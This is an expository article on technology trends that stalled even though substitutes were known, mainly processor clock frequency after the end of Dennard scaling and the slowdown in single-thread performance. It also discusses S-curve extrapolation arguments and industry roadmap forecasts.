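# Technology performance trends that stalled despite available substitutes

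## What it means for a technology trend to stall when substitutes exist

Engineers often track a technology by a single number, such as a processor's clock speed in gigahertz or an airliner's cruising speed in knots. Many of these metrics have grown exponentially for decades, multiplying by about the same factor over equal periods, so they form a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) calls this regularity Generalized Moore's Law, after the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Each technology has its own yearly rate, which stays roughly constant over the long run.

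A trend stalls when the growth rate of its metric falls to zero, or to a small fraction of what it was, and stays there. Some stalls need little explanation because the method in use hit a physical limit and nobody knew another. Other trends stalled even though engineers knew of a substitute, a different method that could have kept the same metric rising. Four such cases recur below. Processor clock frequency, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, rose for decades and stopped rising in the mid-2000s. Single-thread performance, the speed at which a processor runs one sequential program, slowed sharply at about the same time but did not stop improving. The cruising speed of ordinary airliners has hardly changed since the early jets. Areal density, the number of bits a hard disk stores per square inch of surface, grew very fast and then slowly for more than a decade.

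All four bear on a common argument for extrapolation, which holds that a long trend can outlive any one of the methods behind it.

### The argument from stacked S-curves

*Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) summarizes the textbook account of how a single technology improves. A unit of effort produces little improvement while the technology is new, more as engineers come to understand it, and less again as it approaches its limits, so performance plotted against time or effort follows an S-shaped curve. *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) gives a similar account in terms of barriers and breakthroughs. A breakthrough opens a new area of research, where returns are highest early on and decline as engineers exhaust the area and reach the next barrier.

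Forecasters usually write the S-curve as a logistic function, one of the two forms that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, lists as the most used:

Y = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

Here Y is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, b sets the steepness and a fixes the starting point. The growth rate of Y is b × (1 − Y/L). At one percent of the ceiling, the method grows at almost its full rate b. At ten percent, it still grows at 90 percent of b, so its line on a logarithmic chart still looks straight. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved and performance can at most double. A method that starts out improving tenfold per decade needs about 19 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, compared with under ten years at its original pace.

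The S-curves in this argument describe performance, but the same curve also describes how a product spreads among buyers, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) treats them as separate curves. The ceiling of the diffusion curve is the size of the market. Sales of a product can saturate while its performance is still improving, and a product can keep spreading for years after its performance stalls.

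If every method eventually levels off, exponential growth can last a century only if new methods keep replacing old ones. The best-known account of this process is *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argues that a method, which he calls a paradigm, delivers exponential growth until its potential is used up, and that a new paradigm takes over as the old one nears its natural limit. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, plotted by the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Growth continued through all four transitions and sped up, from a doubling every three years before 1950 to a doubling every year when he wrote. He pointed out the "cascade of smaller 'S' curves"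 in a caption to two charts of communications technology. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he described the overall course of technology as "a cascade of S-curves" in his 2005 book.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge similarly pictured hardware improvement as a curve lying on top of the curves of individual technologies. The Livingston plot, which shows particle accelerator energy over time, is a version of this curve from physics. According to *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018), the energy rose mainly because new kinds of machine succeeded one another, and much less because existing ones improved.

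Kurzweil argues that feedback leads to a new method when the old one reaches its limits. Engineers use the products of one stage to build the next, as when they design new computers on existing ones, and as computing gets cheaper, people spend more on advancing it. In his small model, computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Computing power therefore grows exponentially, or faster than exponentially when the model includes growing expenditure.

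The model doesn't represent separate methods, though. It contains no ceiling, no date when a successor becomes ready and no buyer who decides whether to switch. The smooth handover is an assumption supported by the historical record, chiefly four successful handovers in a field that people study because it grew so much. By 2005 the claim was stronger. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk he gave that year, new paradigms "always arise to keep up the pace", and molecular computing and nanotubes were next in line.

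*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Theodore Modis's reply to Kurzweil's book, argues that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve, including the combined trend across successive methods. Modis estimates that once an S-curve visibly departs from the exponential, it can grow only about another tenfold. That agrees with the logistic arithmetic above, where the bend starts to show at around a tenth of the ceiling. But this helps a forecaster only if the ceiling of the whole succession is known, and that ceiling is what is in dispute. The stalled trends raise the narrower objection that the next method may exist and still come late. This objection holds even if no final ceiling is in sight.

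### What a late successor costs

Suppose that each method multiplies performance by 10 over a decade and then stops improving. If each of three methods starts the year its predecessor stops, performance after 30 years is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times the original. If the second method arrives ten years late, and the third is therefore also delayed by ten years, performance after 30 years is only 10 × 10 = 100 times the original.

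| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every method on time | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Second method ten years late | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Second method never arrives | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the delay, the chart is flat for a decade and the 30-year gain is 100 times. Spread evenly, that is about 4.6 times per decade, or 17 percent a year instead of 26. For any delay of d years, up to 20, the gain by year 30 is 10^((30 − d)/10), so a successor that arrives five years late reduces the gain to about 316 times.

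The growth rate recovers fully in the third decade, but performance reaches 1,000 only in year 40 and stays ten years behind the original line for as long as later methods keep to schedule. A forecast made in year 10 by extending the straight line would be ten times too high in both year 20 and year 30. On a chart of a whole century, with ten methods and one lost decade, performance still grows by an average of 7.9 times per decade, and the flat stretch looks like a small step. A long chart such as Kurzweil's can therefore be poor evidence about the next ten years even when it is good evidence about a century.

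The example leaves open whether a new method replaces the old one or adds to it, but the delay is calculated the same way in both cases. Kurzweil says that independent innovations generally multiply one another's effect, although he assumes more cautiously in his model that computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge. Some analysts have fitted AI progress as a product of two S-curves, so that one method multiplies the effect of the other.

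The S-curve model does not specify when a successor technology will arrive. Ayres held that breakthroughs and barriers are not random, since they depend on the laws of nature and the state of neighboring technologies, but he thought their exact timing was very hard to predict. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) similarly warns that extrapolating a trend may fail if the forces that drove it change substantially. In a trend built from successive technologies, one of those forces is the timely arrival of each successor.

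### Three senses of "available"

Whether a successor counts as late depends on what "available" means. People use the word for a method that works in a laboratory, one that customers can buy, or one that gives customers more for their money than the old method does. These stages can be many years apart.

Kurzweil's list of successors to the flat silicon chip counted technologies as available if they worked in the laboratory. He mentioned nanotube circuits, "already working in laboratories", along with optical, DNA and quantum computing among others, and concluded that there were more than enough candidates to keep computation growing for a long time. Ayres's history of inventions suggests caution, because inventors typically worked for years or decades before they had a successful prototype, and many more years passed after the Wright brothers' first success before anyone had an aircraft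 ready for the market. Some inventions also had to wait for advances in another industry. Seventeenth-century scientists knew that navigators needed a clock that a ship's motion would not disturb, but the spring-wound chronometer that solved the problem required good spring steel, which was hard to make before Benjamin Huntsman's crucible process of the 1740s.

Even a better substitute that is already on sale may take over slowly or not at all. Adner and Kapoor studied lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, from 1972 to 2009, when equipment makers launched ten new generations of tools. Each could print finer features than the dominant generation when it first went on sale, and customers knew this and wanted finer features. Some generations took over quickly. Others, including the one that used ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 248 nanometers, took much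 longer. Three generations, which used electron beams, X-rays and 157-nanometer light, never came into wide use despite years of development.

Adner and Kapoor explain the differences by distinguishing a technology's performance in development from its performance in customers' hands. A lithography tool needs a mask, which carries the pattern, and a resist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. A new tool cannot deliver its resolution in a factory until its masks and resists are ready, just as an electric car is worth less to a driver with nowhere to charge it. Meanwhile, the old technology may keep improving. The smallest feature a tool can print is k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures the light-gathering power of the lens, and k₁ depends on the mask and the resist. A new generation of tools might cut λ, but chemists could extend the life of existing tools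 by lowering k₁. On this account, substitution is fastest when the new technology depends little on other components or infrastructure and the old one has little room to improve, and slowest when both conditions are reversed.

This evidence shows that substitutes can fail even when they are better and available to buy, which is a reason not to assume that the next method will succeed. But chipmakers kept shrinking their circuits at a steady pace, partly because the old tools could be improved more than expected. The ceiling L in the logistic formula is an estimate, and engineers sometimes raise it. A failed substitute leads to a stall only when the old method cannot be improved enough to make up for it.

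The trend in a metric usually depends most on the third date, when the new method becomes competitive in cost, counting everything the customer must buy or change to use it. Progress can stall even if the new method goes on sale well before the old one stops improving. Suppose the new method offers a tenth of the old one's performance for the same money, and both improve tenfold per decade. The new method stays at a tenth of the old one's performance until the old one stops improving, and then needs ten years to catch up. Buyers with a fixed budget see no improvement during that decade.

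A successor can also fail this test because nobody wants the extra performance enough to pay for it. The record for aircraft speed rose through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about the use of S-curves in arguments over AI, says the last generation had reached its limit and there was no economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. To foresee that stall, a forecaster would have had to consider funding as well as engine technology.

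### A stall in the metric and a stall in the service

People usually buy a service, such as a finished calculation or a journey, and a performance metric is one of several things that determine how good that service is. If the service is the product of two factors, and one stays flat while the other grows tenfold per decade, the service still grows tenfold per decade. Engineers who find one factor getting expensive to improve will work on the other. This change of metric can permanently stall the old trend without leaving customers worse off.

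The shift may start with buyers. Adner and Kapoor cite Clayton Christensen's observation that customers who already have more than they need on the main measure of performance may switch to a product that is worse on that measure but better on another. Price changes can also start the shift. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) finds that performance trends often plateau for decades, and suggests that cheaper fuel could weaken the incentive to build more efficient tractors. Engineers could then know how to improve the metric but have no reason to.

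A stalled metric refutes the claim that this metric would keep growing because a substitute was available, but not a claim about the wider service, which needs its own data. Defenders of extrapolation can abuse this distinction, because they can nearly always find, after the fact, some related quantity that kept rising. Holding forecasters to the metric they named beforehand prevents this.

Kurzweil considered the number of transistors on a chip too narrow a measure and chose calculations per second per dollar instead. In the same essay, however, he also expected speed to rise reliably. Every two years a chip would hold twice as many transistors, and the circuits would run twice as fast because electrons had less far to travel. A stall in clock frequency contradicts this expectation about speed, but it counts against the trend he chose only if growth in calculations per second per dollar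 slowed as well.

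## Why processor clock frequency stopped rising

A processor's clock is an electrical signal that alternates between high and low at a fixed rate. In each cycle, signals pass through a stretch of circuitry, and the processor stores the results before the next cycle begins. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles per second. In *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, Gruener traces a 25-year rise in clock frequency from 5 MHz in Intel's 8088 of 1979 to 3.8 GHz in its Pentium 4, a factor of more than 750, or about 30 percent a year.

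In the two decades after 2004, the highest clock frequency among the processors Intel sold grew by less than 3 percent a year, a small fraction of the earlier rate. For the first few years, growth was close to zero. Transistors kept getting smaller and faster throughout, but running them all at full speed would have produced more heat than an ordinary computer could get rid of.

### One generation of Dennard scaling

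A digital circuit uses most of its energy when its output changes between 0 and 1, because it has to move electric charge onto or off a wire. The energy per change is proportional to C × V². Here V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the circuit must move for each volt. A circuit that switches f times a second therefore dissipates

P = C × V² × f

Dynamic power rises in proportion to frequency but with the square of voltage, so a modest cut in voltage leaves room for a large increase in frequency. The fuller formula in AnandTech's *The brakes on CPU power* also includes the share of circuits that switch in a typical cycle.

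In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) sets out their rules. A new generation of chips typically shrank every length to about 0.7 of its previous value. Capacitance fell by the same factor because the wires were shorter, and the transistors switched in about 0.7 of the time, so the clock could run 1.4 times as fast. The table works through one generation, first with the voltage falling as Dennard proposed and then with it fixed.

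| Multiplied by, in one generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length and width | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Capacitance per transistor (C) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage (V) | 0.7 | 1 |
| Frequency (f) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor (C × V² × f) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Area per transistor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 2 |

Under Dennard scaling, the voltage falls with each generation, and each transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area of its predecessor. A square millimeter of chip then holds twice as many transistors, switching 1.4 times as fast, without giving off more heat. If the voltage stays fixed, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, so power per unit area doubles. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) projected this for chips then being planned,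 with power per unit area rising fourfold in two generations.

Even at fixed voltage and clock frequency, power per unit area still rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation, because the number of transistors in that area doubles while the capacitance of each falls only to 0.7 of its previous value. Dennard and colleagues found that a small reduction in voltage could keep power per unit area constant over two generations. Each processor would then be about 32 percent faster after those two generations, whereas ideal scaling would have doubled its speed.

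The industry had never followed the ideal rule exactly. Manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the 1990s so that new chips would work in existing systems, and then began to lower it. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* describes the voltage as falling roughly in proportion to transistor size until the 130-nanometer generation. *CPU DB*, which draws on a database of 790 processors, reports a slower decline, with voltage more nearly proportional to the square root of transistor size. Both papers report that power per unit area rose about 30-fold.

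Chipmakers could accept that increase because early processors produced little heat. The National Research Council notes that 7 watts was a very large amount of power for one chip in the early 1980s. Part of the rise in clock frequency came from using up this spare capacity for heat, which could happen only once.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, exceeds a threshold voltage. Below the threshold, an energy barrier holds back the electrons. But the electrons in a warm chip have a range of energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier, so a transistor that is off still leaks a little current:

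I_leak = I₀ × e^(−V_th / (α × kT/q))

V_th is the threshold voltage, I₀ is a constant, and α, usually about 1.3, depends on how well the gate controls the barrier. The term kT/q is the electrons' thermal energy expressed as a voltage. It depends only on temperature, so at room temperature it is about 26 millivolts however small the transistor is.

The National Research Council's rule of thumb is that leakage grows tenfold each time the threshold voltage drops by 100 millivolts, so a reduction from 800 to 300 millivolts multiplies it by 100,000. Thresholds were originally around 800 millivolts, and engineers could lower them for many generations before leakage became noticeable. By the generation with 90-nanometer features, which reached the market around 2004, leakage was a significant part of total power. High-performance chips had reached the best balance, where leakage is about 30 percent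 of dynamic power, and any further cut in the threshold would have added more leakage power than it saved in dynamic power.

Once the threshold voltage stopped falling, the supply voltage had to stop falling too, because the current a transistor delivers is roughly proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, lowering the supply from 1.0 to 0.7 volts halves the energy of each switching event but cuts the current by 43 percent. The transistor then switches more slowly, although the purpose of shrinking it was to make it faster. Supply voltages settled at around one volt.

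Current also leaked through the thin insulating layer under the gate. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), this leakage became significant when the layer was less than seven atoms thick. Engineers did have a substitute for this layer. In 2007 chipmakers redesigned the gate and its insulator with materials such as hafnium oxide, which work in a thicker layer. Transistors kept shrinking, but the new insulator could not stop electrons from crossing the barrier inside the transistor, and clock frequency did not resume its earlier growth.

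Once voltage could no longer fall, the remaining limit was how much heat a chip could give off. The National Research Council found no microprocessor above about 130 watts in data up to 2010 and called this the physical limit of air cooling. *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, Kahng's 2013 review of the industry's planning process, describes the same 130 watts as "market-driven". That description fits later events better, since Intel now sells desktop chips that draw more than 250 watts to buyers willing to install large coolers. The limit depended on the cost, size and noise of cooling that most customers would accept.

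Raising the power limit, however, would have increased clock speed only slightly. To run a finished design faster, engineers usually have to raise its voltage. If voltage must rise in proportion to frequency, power grows with the cube of frequency, so doubling the permitted power raises the clock by only 26 percent. By the same rough rule, a chip that dissipates 130 watts at 3.8 GHz would need about 3,600 watts to run at 11.5 GHz. Only better transistors could have made such a speed practical, but each new generation now improved them less than Dennard's rules had predicted.

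### The contribution of deeper pipelines

Only about half of the earlier growth in clock frequency came from smaller transistors. The other half came from pipelining, which divides the handling of an instruction into stages so that the processor can work on several instructions at once. A clock cycle has to be long enough for the slowest stage, so dividing the work into more and shorter stages lets the clock run faster with the same transistors.

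Engineers measure the length of a stage in gate delays. The standard unit is the time an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, takes to drive four copies of itself. This time shrinks along with the transistors, so a stage that takes fewer gate delays reflects a change in design. *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*, by Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues, uses this unit to separate the effects of faster transistors and shorter stages in seven generations of Intel processors. From 1990 to 2002, clock frequency rose about 60-fold, from 33 MHz to 2 GHz, or nearly 40 percent a year. Faster transistors contributed a factor of 8, and shorter stages, which went from 84 gate delays to 12, contributed a factor of 7.

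An annual rate of 40 percent was therefore the product of two rates of about 18 percent. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that processors would have been running at only around 500 MHz by the early 2010s if designers had relied on faster transistors alone. Intel's 386, introduced in 1985, had a two-stage pipeline, while the last main version of the Pentium 4, code-named Prescott, had more than 30 stages.

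To find out how much further designers could shorten pipeline stages, Hrishikesh and colleagues simulated a processor similar to the Alpha 21264, a fast design of the time, on a standard set of test programs. They varied the useful work per stage from 2 to 16 gate delays. Every stage also needs about 1.8 gate delays of overhead to store its results and allow for imprecision in the clock signal, which takes up a larger share of the cycle as stages get shorter. Shorter stages also make the pipeline longer, so it wastes more cycles when one instruction has to wait for another's result or when the processor guesses wrongly which instructions come next. In a simple version of the processor, cutting the useful work per stage from 10 to 6 gate delays raised the clock frequency by about 50 percent but performance by only about 9 percent.

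Ordinary programs ran fastest when each pipeline stage contained 6 gate delays of useful work, or nearly 8 gate delays including overhead. With the simulated 100-nanometer transistors, this gave a clock frequency of 3.6 GHz. Intel's chips were already at 12 gate delays per stage, so this source of growth could raise frequency by at most a factor of about 1.5. Hrishikesh and colleagues estimated that the remaining gain in performance was at most a factor of 2.

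The optimal cycle length can change. An earlier study of the Cray-1S supercomputer put it at the equivalent of about 11 gate delays, and the figure fell as designers added fast on-chip memory and reduced the overhead. But 6 to 8 gate delays is also about the shortest cycle for which engineers could generate a clean clock signal, according to Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002).

Power use, which the simulation did not count, made short stages even less attractive. In an analysis of Intel's designs cited by the National Research Council, which removed the effect of better transistors, the Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the i486 but used 23 times as much power, so each instruction took about 4 times as much energy. When heat became the limiting factor, designers went back to doing more work per stage. Even if voltage had kept falling on schedule, the end of deeper pipelining would have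 cut the growth of clock frequency from about 40 percent a year to about 18 percent. The end of voltage scaling then removed most of the remaining growth.

### The roadmap to 28 GHz

The semiconductor industry published its plans in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which coordinated chipmakers and their suppliers in Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, presented the 2001 edition's targets for high-performance processors. The table combines that edition's clock frequencies with its transistor specifications.

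| Year | Clock frequency (GHz) | Supply voltage (V) | Threshold voltage (mV) | Leakage per unit of transistor width (2001 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 190 | 1 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 120 | 10 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 50 | 100 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 21 | 300 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 0.5 | 3 | 700 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 1,000 |

These targets were more cautious than assuming constant growth of 40 percent a year from 2001, which would have led to about 260 GHz in 2016. The roadmap's planners recognized that pipelining could add little more speed. They assumed that transistors would keep getting faster at the historical rate of about 17 percent a year, and projected that frequency would grow at only that rate after 2007.

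That assumption required the supply voltage to fall to a third of its 2001 level and the threshold voltage to fall almost to zero, with a thousandfold rise in leakage. In his slides, Kahng warned of serious power problems and described both the "speed knob" and the "power knob" as running out. He also explained that the roadmap's color coding marked requirements that nobody had a solution for.

The target for 2004 was nearly right, since Intel was selling a 3.8 GHz chip by the end of that year. In 2010, when the target was 11.5 GHz, the fastest commercial processor, in an IBM mainframe, ran at 5.2 GHz, and desktop chips still ran below 4 GHz at factory settings. The 2016 target was more than five times the frequency processors actually reached.

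Kahng later recounted that in 2007 the planners accepted the limit of 130 watts per chip and lowered their forecast of clock frequency growth to 8 percent a year. By 2013 the forecast was 4 percent. He admits in a footnote that product frequencies were already visibly flattening when the group chose 8 percent. Its members felt that forecasting zero growth would discourage work on transistors and circuits that other products needed. The roadmap was partly a tool for setting suppliers' goals, so it is weak evidence of what informed people expected.

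Specialists had described the obstacle long before. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online review of the technical literature, quotes a warning in Dennard's 1974 paper that leakage below the threshold would not scale. It also describes a 1995 paper, co-written by Dennard, which concluded that leakage would remain a fairly minor problem until 2004, close to when it became a major one. Nobody could know in advance whether engineers would find a way around it, as they had with many earlier obstacles.

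Confident forecasts of 10 GHz were common. Shen (1999), in a university lecture titled *Replenishing the Microarchitecture Treasure Chest*, expected processors to reach that speed by 2009. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* predicted that the Pentium 4 design would reach 8 to 10 GHz within five years, because the clock frequency of Intel's previous design had risen almost ninefold over its life. Intel encouraged such hopes, and bit-tech's *Marketing blunders of our time* quotes the company's George Alfs as saying that the design could "scale to 10 GHz in its lifetime".

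A chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book showed clock speed growing exponentially until 2016. According to its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed*, the data for 1976 to 1999 came from a historical study of personal computers, but all the points from 2001 to 2016 came from the 2002 update of the industry roadmap. These later points were industry targets that assumed the trend would continue, so they could not support the claim that it would.

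### The end of the Pentium 4

By the time the book came out, Intel had changed course. AnandTech recounted in early 2005 that Intel's Pentium 4 had doubled in clock speed in two years, reaching 3.06 GHz in November 2002. At that pace it would have reached nearly 7 GHz by early 2005, but it had reached only 3.8 GHz, about 25 percent more than in November 2002.

In May 2004 Intel canceled Tejas, its planned next Pentium 4 chip, and a related server chip (Burt, 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*). R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to power consumption and difficulty making high-frequency chips with the new 90-nanometer process. Intel moved the engineers to chips with two processor cores, which it brought forward by 12 to 18 months.

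In October the company also cancelled a 4 GHz version of the existing Pentium 4, which it had already postponed once. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) still predicted that Intel would pass 4 GHz in 2006. But in an interview with Gibson (2004), *Intels Barrett*, Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, said that running more transistors faster now produced too much heat. He said Intel would use its additional transistors for other purposes and "leave the speed game on the side", a change he called "the right-hand turn".

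### Why no substitute restored the trend

Processors had run into a power limit once before, and a substitute had solved the problem. In the early 1980s, most microprocessors used nMOS circuits, which drew power even when idle. CMOS circuits, invented in 1963, drew significant power only while switching. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that a CMOS processor used about a tenth as much power as a similar nMOS chip. CMOS circuits were slower at first, but they could keep shrinking for decades, and the industry adopted them.

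A standard textbook on digital circuits, quoted in the online review of the leakage problem, stated in both its 1995 and 2003 editions that power was becoming a problem for CMOS too, and that "this time there does not seem to be a new technology around the corner". Engineers knew of faster technologies, but these either had the same leakage problem as silicon or required conditions that an ordinary computer could not provide.

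Water cooling removes more heat from a chip than air cooling does, but it raises speed only modestly because power rises so steeply with frequency. Refrigeration helps more because it also reduces the thermal energy that causes leakage. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the thermal voltage kT/q is about a quarter of its value at room temperature, so engineers can lower the threshold voltage without increasing leakage. Electrons also move more easily through cold silicon.

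Dennard and colleagues estimated that cooling chips to 77 kelvin could make them up to twice as fast. They also reported test circuits, redesigned for −50 °C, in which the product of power and delay improved by a factor of about 2.5. Some mainframes used chilled chips, but the method never spread widely. The cost and power consumption of a refrigerator usually outweigh its benefits, especially in a home or office, and the National Research Council adds that refrigeration makes systems harder to test, repair and keep reliable. Hobbyists have used liquid helium to push Intel desktop chips slightly past 9 GHz, long enough to record the speed. That is about 50 percent above the chip's normal peak, or a little over one year of growth at the old rate.

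**Other semiconductors.** Electrons move faster in gallium arsenide than in silicon. In 1993 the Cray-3 supercomputer, built from gallium arsenide chips, ran at nearly 500 MHz, when the fastest silicon microprocessors ran at about 200 MHz. Its maker found almost no customers and went bankrupt in 1995. Small circuits made from indium phosphide can run at more than 100 GHz, but they draw current continuously, as nMOS did, so a processor with many millions of such transistors would overheat.

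High-speed materials lose most of their advantage over silicon in a low-power design like CMOS. The National Research Council describes a comparison in which transistors made from the best of several such materials were only about twice as good as silicon ones at equal power. These transistors, like those made from carbon nanotubes, nanowires or graphene, control current by raising and lowering an energy barrier. Electrons leak across the barrier in all of them, which keeps the threshold and supply voltages from falling.

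Escaping that limit requires a device that works on a different principle, and the council found serious problems with each candidate. Transistors that rely on quantum tunneling can switch on over a smaller voltage range, but they tend to deliver too little current to be fast. Tiny mechanical relays might work at a few tenths of a volt, but each would take around a nanosecond to move, which is several cycles of a Pentium 4. The council judged that any new device would need at least a decade to reach volume production. In the previous section's terms, these substitutes worked only in a laboratory, if at all, and none was close to competitive in cost.

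The fastest digital circuits use superconductors, which carry current without resistance when very cold. These circuits represent data as voltage pulses that last only picoseconds and use very little energy. Researchers have run a simple superconducting frequency divider at 770 GHz, and in the 2000s Japanese groups built small experimental processors with clocks of roughly 15 to 25 GHz. On speed alone, superconducting logic could have kept clock frequencies rising for many years.

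The circuits have to operate at about 4 kelvin, however, where removing one watt of heat takes several hundred watts or more of refrigeration. The test processors contained only thousands of switching elements at a time when silicon chips had hundreds of millions of transistors. Superconducting technology also lacks a fast memory of comparable density, so a fast processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. In 1983, IBM abandoned a large project to build a superconducting computer, when memory was already a problem and ordinary silicon was improving fast. When silicon clock speeds stalled two decades later, a superconducting chip still could not replace the processor in a desktop or laptop computer.

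### Clock speeds in 2026

The highest factory ratings on sale in 2026 are still around 6 GHz. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, a desktop chip from 2024, can reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts on its best cores, and AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X can reach 5.7 GHz. IBM's z17 mainframe runs steadily at 5.5 GHz, the same speed as a model IBM introduced in 2012. Intel's 6.2 GHz is 63 percent higher than the 3.8 GHz available in 2004, although the 2004 figure is a steady speed and the newer one a brief peak. At the growth rate of the 1990s, an increase of that size took about a year and a half.

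## Why single-thread performance slowed and parallel chips took over

A processor can run a program faster without a faster clock if it gets more done in each cycle. The running time is the product of three terms, a formula that Patterson (2023), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, calls the "Iron Law" of processor performance:

Time per program = instructions per program × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

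A program of 10 billion instructions that averages one cycle per instruction takes 2.5 seconds at 4 GHz, where each cycle lasts 0.25 nanoseconds. Halving the number of instructions, the cycles per instruction or the length of a cycle halves the time, but cutting one can increase another. In the 1980s, processors with complex instructions needed about three quarters as many instructions per program as processors with simple ones. But each complex instruction took about six times as many cycles, so the simple designs were about four times as fast.

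Once clock frequency stopped rising, the time per cycle stopped falling. The number of instructions executed depends on the program, the compiler that translates it, and the instruction set, which manufacturers had to keep compatible with existing software. That left designers to reduce the number of cycles per instruction.

### Running several instructions at once

Many instructions in a sequential program do not depend on one another. A processor can calculate b + c and e + f at the same time, but it needs both results before it can multiply them. Engineers call this instruction-level parallelism. The hardware detects independent instructions while the program runs, so programmers do not have to change their code.

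Pipelining already exploits some of this parallelism. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018) describes two further techniques that became common in the 1990s. A superscalar processor handles several instructions in every pipeline stage, which can bring the average below one cycle per instruction. Out-of-order execution lets a processor waiting for data from memory run later instructions that do not need that data.

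Branches make it difficult to keep a processor's pipeline full. A branch is an instruction that determines which instructions come next, often based on a result the processor has not yet calculated. The processor predicts the outcome and carries on, which is called speculation. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work done since the branch and starts again from there.

A processor with a 15-stage pipeline that starts four instructions per cycle can have 60 instructions in progress. About a quarter of instructions are branches, so the processor relies on about 15 guesses at once about which way a branch will go. If each guess is right with probability p, all 15 are right with probability p¹⁵. With 95 percent accuracy, all 15 would be right less than half the time. Limiting wasted work to 10 percent of the time requires p to be at least 0.9^(1/15), or 99.3 percent, and few general-purpose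 programs have branches that predictable. On an Intel Core i7 running standard test programs, an average of 19 percent of instructions were wasted, and the processor used further energy to restore its earlier state.

Wider processors, which can execute more instructions per cycle, are also disproportionately complex. González explains that the wiring that passes results directly between calculating units grows with the square of the number of units, and that the processor has to search further ahead in the program for independent instructions. Width leveled off at around four instructions per cycle. Fred Pollack's rule of thumb is that performance grows with the square root of a processor's area, so doubling its transistors makes it only about 40 percent faster.

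Work per cycle had already leveled off once, before clock frequency did. According to *The End of an Era in Processor Evolution*, it grew about tenfold per decade until the second generation of superscalar processors. After that, most designers kept overall performance growing by raising clock frequency even faster. When clock frequency stalled too, they had to go back to increasing work per cycle, which was already difficult.

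### How far growth slowed

Single-thread performance slowed sharply but did not stop improving. The usual measure is a set of test programs from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), the opening chapter of a standard textbook on processor design, gives these growth rates for SPEC's integer programs, which do little arithmetic with fractions:

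| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% |
| 2011–2015 | less than 12% |
| From 2015 | 3.5% |

Performance doubles every 20 months at the first of these rates and every 20 years at the last. The later scores may even overstate single-thread performance, because some compilers automatically spread a sequential program over several cores. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) leaves out the six test programs that seem to benefit most from this automatic spreading. On a trend line drawn by eye, mainstream performance still rose 4.6-fold from 2004 to 2012, or 21 percent a year, compared with 28-fold in the previous eight years.

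Nearly all of the later growth came from extra work per cycle. In the same data, a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 from early 2004 scores 8.1, and a 2.9 GHz Intel chip from 2011 scores 31.7. The clock was 9 percent slower, but the score per gigahertz was 4.3 times as high. Some of that gain only recovered work per cycle that Intel had given up with the Pentium 4's very long pipeline. The 2011 chip did 2.9 times as much per gigahertz as the 2005 Athlon 64 from AMD, which had not pursued such high frequencies. Larger on-chip memories also contributed to the growth.

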